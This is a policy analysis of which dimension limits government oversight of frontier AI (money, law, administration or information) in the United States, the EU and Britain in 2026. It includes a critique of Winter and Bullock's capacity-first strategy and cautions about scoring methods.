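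The limiting dimension of AI oversight is the equivalent of a binding constraint. To find it, an analyst can imagine improving one dimension at a time, with the others unchanged, and ask whether a particular oversight task would turn out differently. State A's score of 0.3 for law would hardly matter if its developers did whatever officials asked. Improving one dimension alone can also do harm. Giving officials a new power to block models they cannot judge might mainly produce more bad orders.

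The method works less well for oversight than for growth because economists can measure growth afterwards and check whether they were right, while nobody has a comparable measure of successful oversight. The choice of limiting dimension is therefore a judgement, and the analyst should state what evidence would change it.

### Four answers to what matters most

Writers on AI policy disagree about which dimension matters most, although few of them rank all four.

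The argument for information as the limiting dimension is that everything else depends on it. Khan calls measurement the "keystone dependency" of OpenAI's proposed federal law. The law's evaluations, thresholds, company reports and audits all require ways to measure dangers such as AI speeding up its own development, and no agreed methods exist. Caputo also puts transparency first, because rules based only on the scale of a model's initial training will miss abilities that come from elsewhere. However, part of Khan's argument concerns a scientific gap that every state shares, which cannot explain why one state oversees developers better than another. Cases in which officials had the facts and still could not agree on the danger would count against information as the limit. The Fable dispute was partly such a case, since both sides had Amazon's report.

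Those who favour expertise reply that information is useless to people who cannot interpret it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call recruiting and keeping excellent staff the most important factor in building government capacity for AI, although they also want much more information. Khan similarly argues that the American center, with $100 million a year, would be short of experts more than of computing power, because running a model costs much less than training one. Its proposed duties would also compete for the same few people. The view that expertise is what limits oversight would look wrong if developers kept releasing models that a body full of experts had warned them were dangerous.

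That possibility is the best argument for legal authority. Khan points out that publishing a bad test result does not prevent a release, and that liability after a catastrophe does not undo it. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its proposal for a power to block models that fail their tests. The argument would be weaker if developers regularly delayed profitable releases at the request of a body that could not compel them. OpenAI did limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the American government's request, but only after the Fable order, so the request carried some threat.

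A legislature can increase funding in a single vote, and that money pays for staff, computers and lawyers. Winter and Bullock come closest to treating money as the limit on oversight, but even they describe more funding as necessary and not sufficient. Funded posts that stay empty would be evidence that something else is the limit. The backlog of recruits at the American cybersecurity agency suggests that this can happen, though that agency does different work.

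Of the four, money is the least plausible general limit on oversight, because every state with a leading developer could easily afford more. The rest of the disagreement shrinks when the country and task are specified. For example, Britain could hire another hundred evaluators and still be unable to stop a release. In Washington, a new statute would not give officials the information to decide which models to stop.

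### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, offer the most developed argument for working on capacity first. They rely on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and that this AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
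3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

They conclude from the second assumption that governments should avoid detailed restrictions for now, and from the fourth that governments should prepare to regulate anyway. They want more reporting from companies to governments, protection for whistleblowers, more testing, better security for model weights, and faster hiring, perhaps with a reserve corps of private experts for the government to call on in an emergency.

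Winter and Bullock's best example of a rule that quickly became outdated is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. They would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature.

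They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they argue, the remaining 5% justifies the cost many times over, because so much is at stake. The argument leaves out how much the measure achieves if it works. Suppose that *p* is the chance that it works, *d* is the amount by which it then lowers the probability of disaster, and *V* is the value at stake. It is worth its cost *C* if

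p × d × V > C.

If *p* is 5% and *V* is $10 trillion, a measure that lowers the risk by one part in 10,000 when it works is worth up to $50 million, more than the American center's requested budget. One that lowers it by one part in a million is worth up to $500,000. Winter and Bullock don't estimate *d*, so the calculation cannot show that nearly any spending is worthwhile.

The test is also little help in choosing between projects, since nearly all of them pass if *V* is large enough. Experts and political attention stay scarce even when money is plentiful, and Hausmann and colleagues warned against long lists of worthy measures. Winter and Bullock make a stronger case when they single out hiring.

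People who want binding rules now can use the fourth assumption to support their own case, because laws take years as well. The EU needed more than five years to get from a proposed AI Act to enforcement powers, so a government that waited for clear danger before legislating could have excellent experts but no rules for them to enforce. Winter and Bullock partly answer this objection by suggesting that governments pass conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. But someone must then define and measure the trigger, which is difficult without the measurements that Khan says are missing.

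They also argue that supporters of strict regulation should back capacity in the meantime, because neither a treaty banning frontier development nor a halt to new data centres has a realistic chance of passing soon. They are probably right about those two. But a power to block unsafe models is less sweeping, and senators were negotiating one in September, so governments may not have to choose between capacity and rules. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock, takes up another worry, that the plan is convenient for industry. The plan does require little of the companies and a good deal of taxpayers, but it could still be sensible.

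The opposite fear is that officials who gain the means to intervene will find reasons to use them, or will use them against political opponents. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. They would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they suggest letting governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They think testing, reporting and hiring would be of little use to officials who wanted to abuse their power.

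The Fable order, issued two months after their essay, casts some doubt on that last claim. The official in charge of export controls attributed the analysis behind it to the government's own testing center, and nobody outside could check it. Test results can therefore be the basis for a coercive order even if the testers have no power themselves. But the order also supports Winter and Bullock's warning that an unprepared government may regulate clumsily, and Bullock (2026) was still arguing for their strategy in July. Publishing the criteria for such decisions would reduce the danger without weakening the government's capacity to act.

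### The United States, the EU and Britain in late 2026

The table applies the method to the task of discovering, around the time a model is released, that it is dangerous, and then delaying or withdrawing it. The bodies involved are the Commerce Department, including its AI testing center, and the intelligence agencies in the United States; the AI Office and the rest of the Commission in the EU; and AISI, ministers and Parliament in Britain. "Strong" means that a dimension would usually be adequate for the task even if the developer resisted. For money and staff, it means that there is enough to examine most major models. "Moderate" means adequate only sometimes or with the developer's help, and "weak" means usually inadequate. Brackets show the level of confidence in each judgement.

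| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Weak (medium): $11 million for the testing center in 2026, though intelligence agencies can add their own | Moderate (low): €46.5 million to start the AI Office, which also promotes AI | Strong (high): £66 million for AISI in 2025/26, with £120 million more announced |
| Law | Moderate (low): stopped Fable in June under a statute that fits poorly | Strong (medium): can demand documents, test models and withdraw them | Weak (high): cannot compel access or block a release |
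| Administration | Weak (medium): the testing center has lost staff and two directors this year | Moderate (low): more than 125 staff in 2025, many on other work | Strong (medium): more than 100 technical staff and 30 models tested |
| Information | Moderate (medium): developers share models and findings voluntarily | Moderate (medium): compulsory incident reports, with a disputed exemption for research | Moderate (high): good access, but only with developers' consent |

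None of the three is strong on information. A broader assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), found a similar pattern in which high-income countries were readier overall, but incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border warnings lagged behind other parts of governance.

Administration is probably the limiting dimension in the United States. Even if Congress gave officials clear power to block models, they would still have to decide which ones to block, and the June order showed how hard it was for them to defend such a decision. More money alone would go to a center with no permanent leader, and new evaluators would take months to become useful. A larger and more settled staff could make better use of the access that developers already offer and give any future order firmer grounds. OpenAI's proposed special hiring rules would only partly help because, as Khan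 notes, they speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap.

This conclusion could change. If a court held that export controls do not cover a model that customers use over the internet, law would become the limit. If the intelligence agencies turned out to have a large team of evaluators, the rating for administration would be too low. And if the center got the $28 million it requested and filled the new posts within months, the obstacle would have been money.

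Administration also seems to limit the EU, although the EU scores no higher on money and information. The Commission can use its legal powers to obtain information it lacks, so more skilled evaluators would improve both its administration and its information. They would also help it act faster, because it can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation. Winter and Bullock add that slow procedures and political pressure to balance nationalities make hiring harder.

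The Commission reportedly plans to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI this month, which would provide the best evidence so far of which dimension limits oversight. A quick technical judgement that survived a challenge in court would justify a higher rating for administration. If the companies successfully argued that the research exemption covers their tests, the limit would instead be the Commission's legal right to information.

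A lack of legal powers limits oversight in Britain. A right of access would let AISI continue its work if a developer changed its mind about cooperating, and a power to block releases would mean that AISI's findings could stop one. The gain would be confined to Britain. If developers went several years without refusing access, and held back models when AISI advised it, that would suggest that the missing powers matter less than they seem to, while a single refusal over an important model would suggest the opposite. If Parliament did create the powers, the next limit might well be how much a developer would lose by leaving the British market.

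### Errors to look for in other assessments

Assessments reported to decimal places often start as judgements like those in the table. Coding weak, moderate and strong as 1, 2 and 3 gives the EU and Britain the same average, 2.25. Coding them as 1, 2 and 4 puts Britain ahead, by 2.75 to 2.5, while 1, 3 and 4 puts the EU ahead, by 3.25 to 3. All three codings preserve the order of the ratings, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer one. Caperna warns that averaging requires quantities. For ranked categories, an analyst can count how many dimensions each state leads on, but this count is also fragile with so few states and dimensions. Britain leads the EU on two dimensions and trails on one, so a single changed rating could produce a tie.

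Double counting is harder to spot because the same fact usually appears under two names. For instance, the figure of about a dozen technical staff at the American center is an estimate from its budget. Anyone who uses that figure to mark the center down for a small staff, after already marking it down for a small budget, has counted the budget twice and given it half the total weight instead of a quarter. The American rating for administration in the table is therefore based on the departures, though these may also depend partly on the budget if people left because the center was poorly funded. A good check is to list the evidence for each score, cross out anything that appears more than once, and see whether the remaining evidence still supports the scores.

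Analysts also mistake an unused power for a missing one. The Commission has never withdrawn a frontier model, but it has had the power to do so for only four months. If suitable cases arise at random, once a year on average, and the Commission would act on every one, the chance of seeing no withdrawal in four months is e^(−1/3), or about 72%, so the lack of one is almost no evidence of weakness. Developers may also be behaving better because the power exists. The chance of seeing no withdrawal in five years would be less than 1%, and an analyst would then have to ask whether suitable cases were rarer than expected, whether officials had chosen not to act, or whether they had tried and failed.
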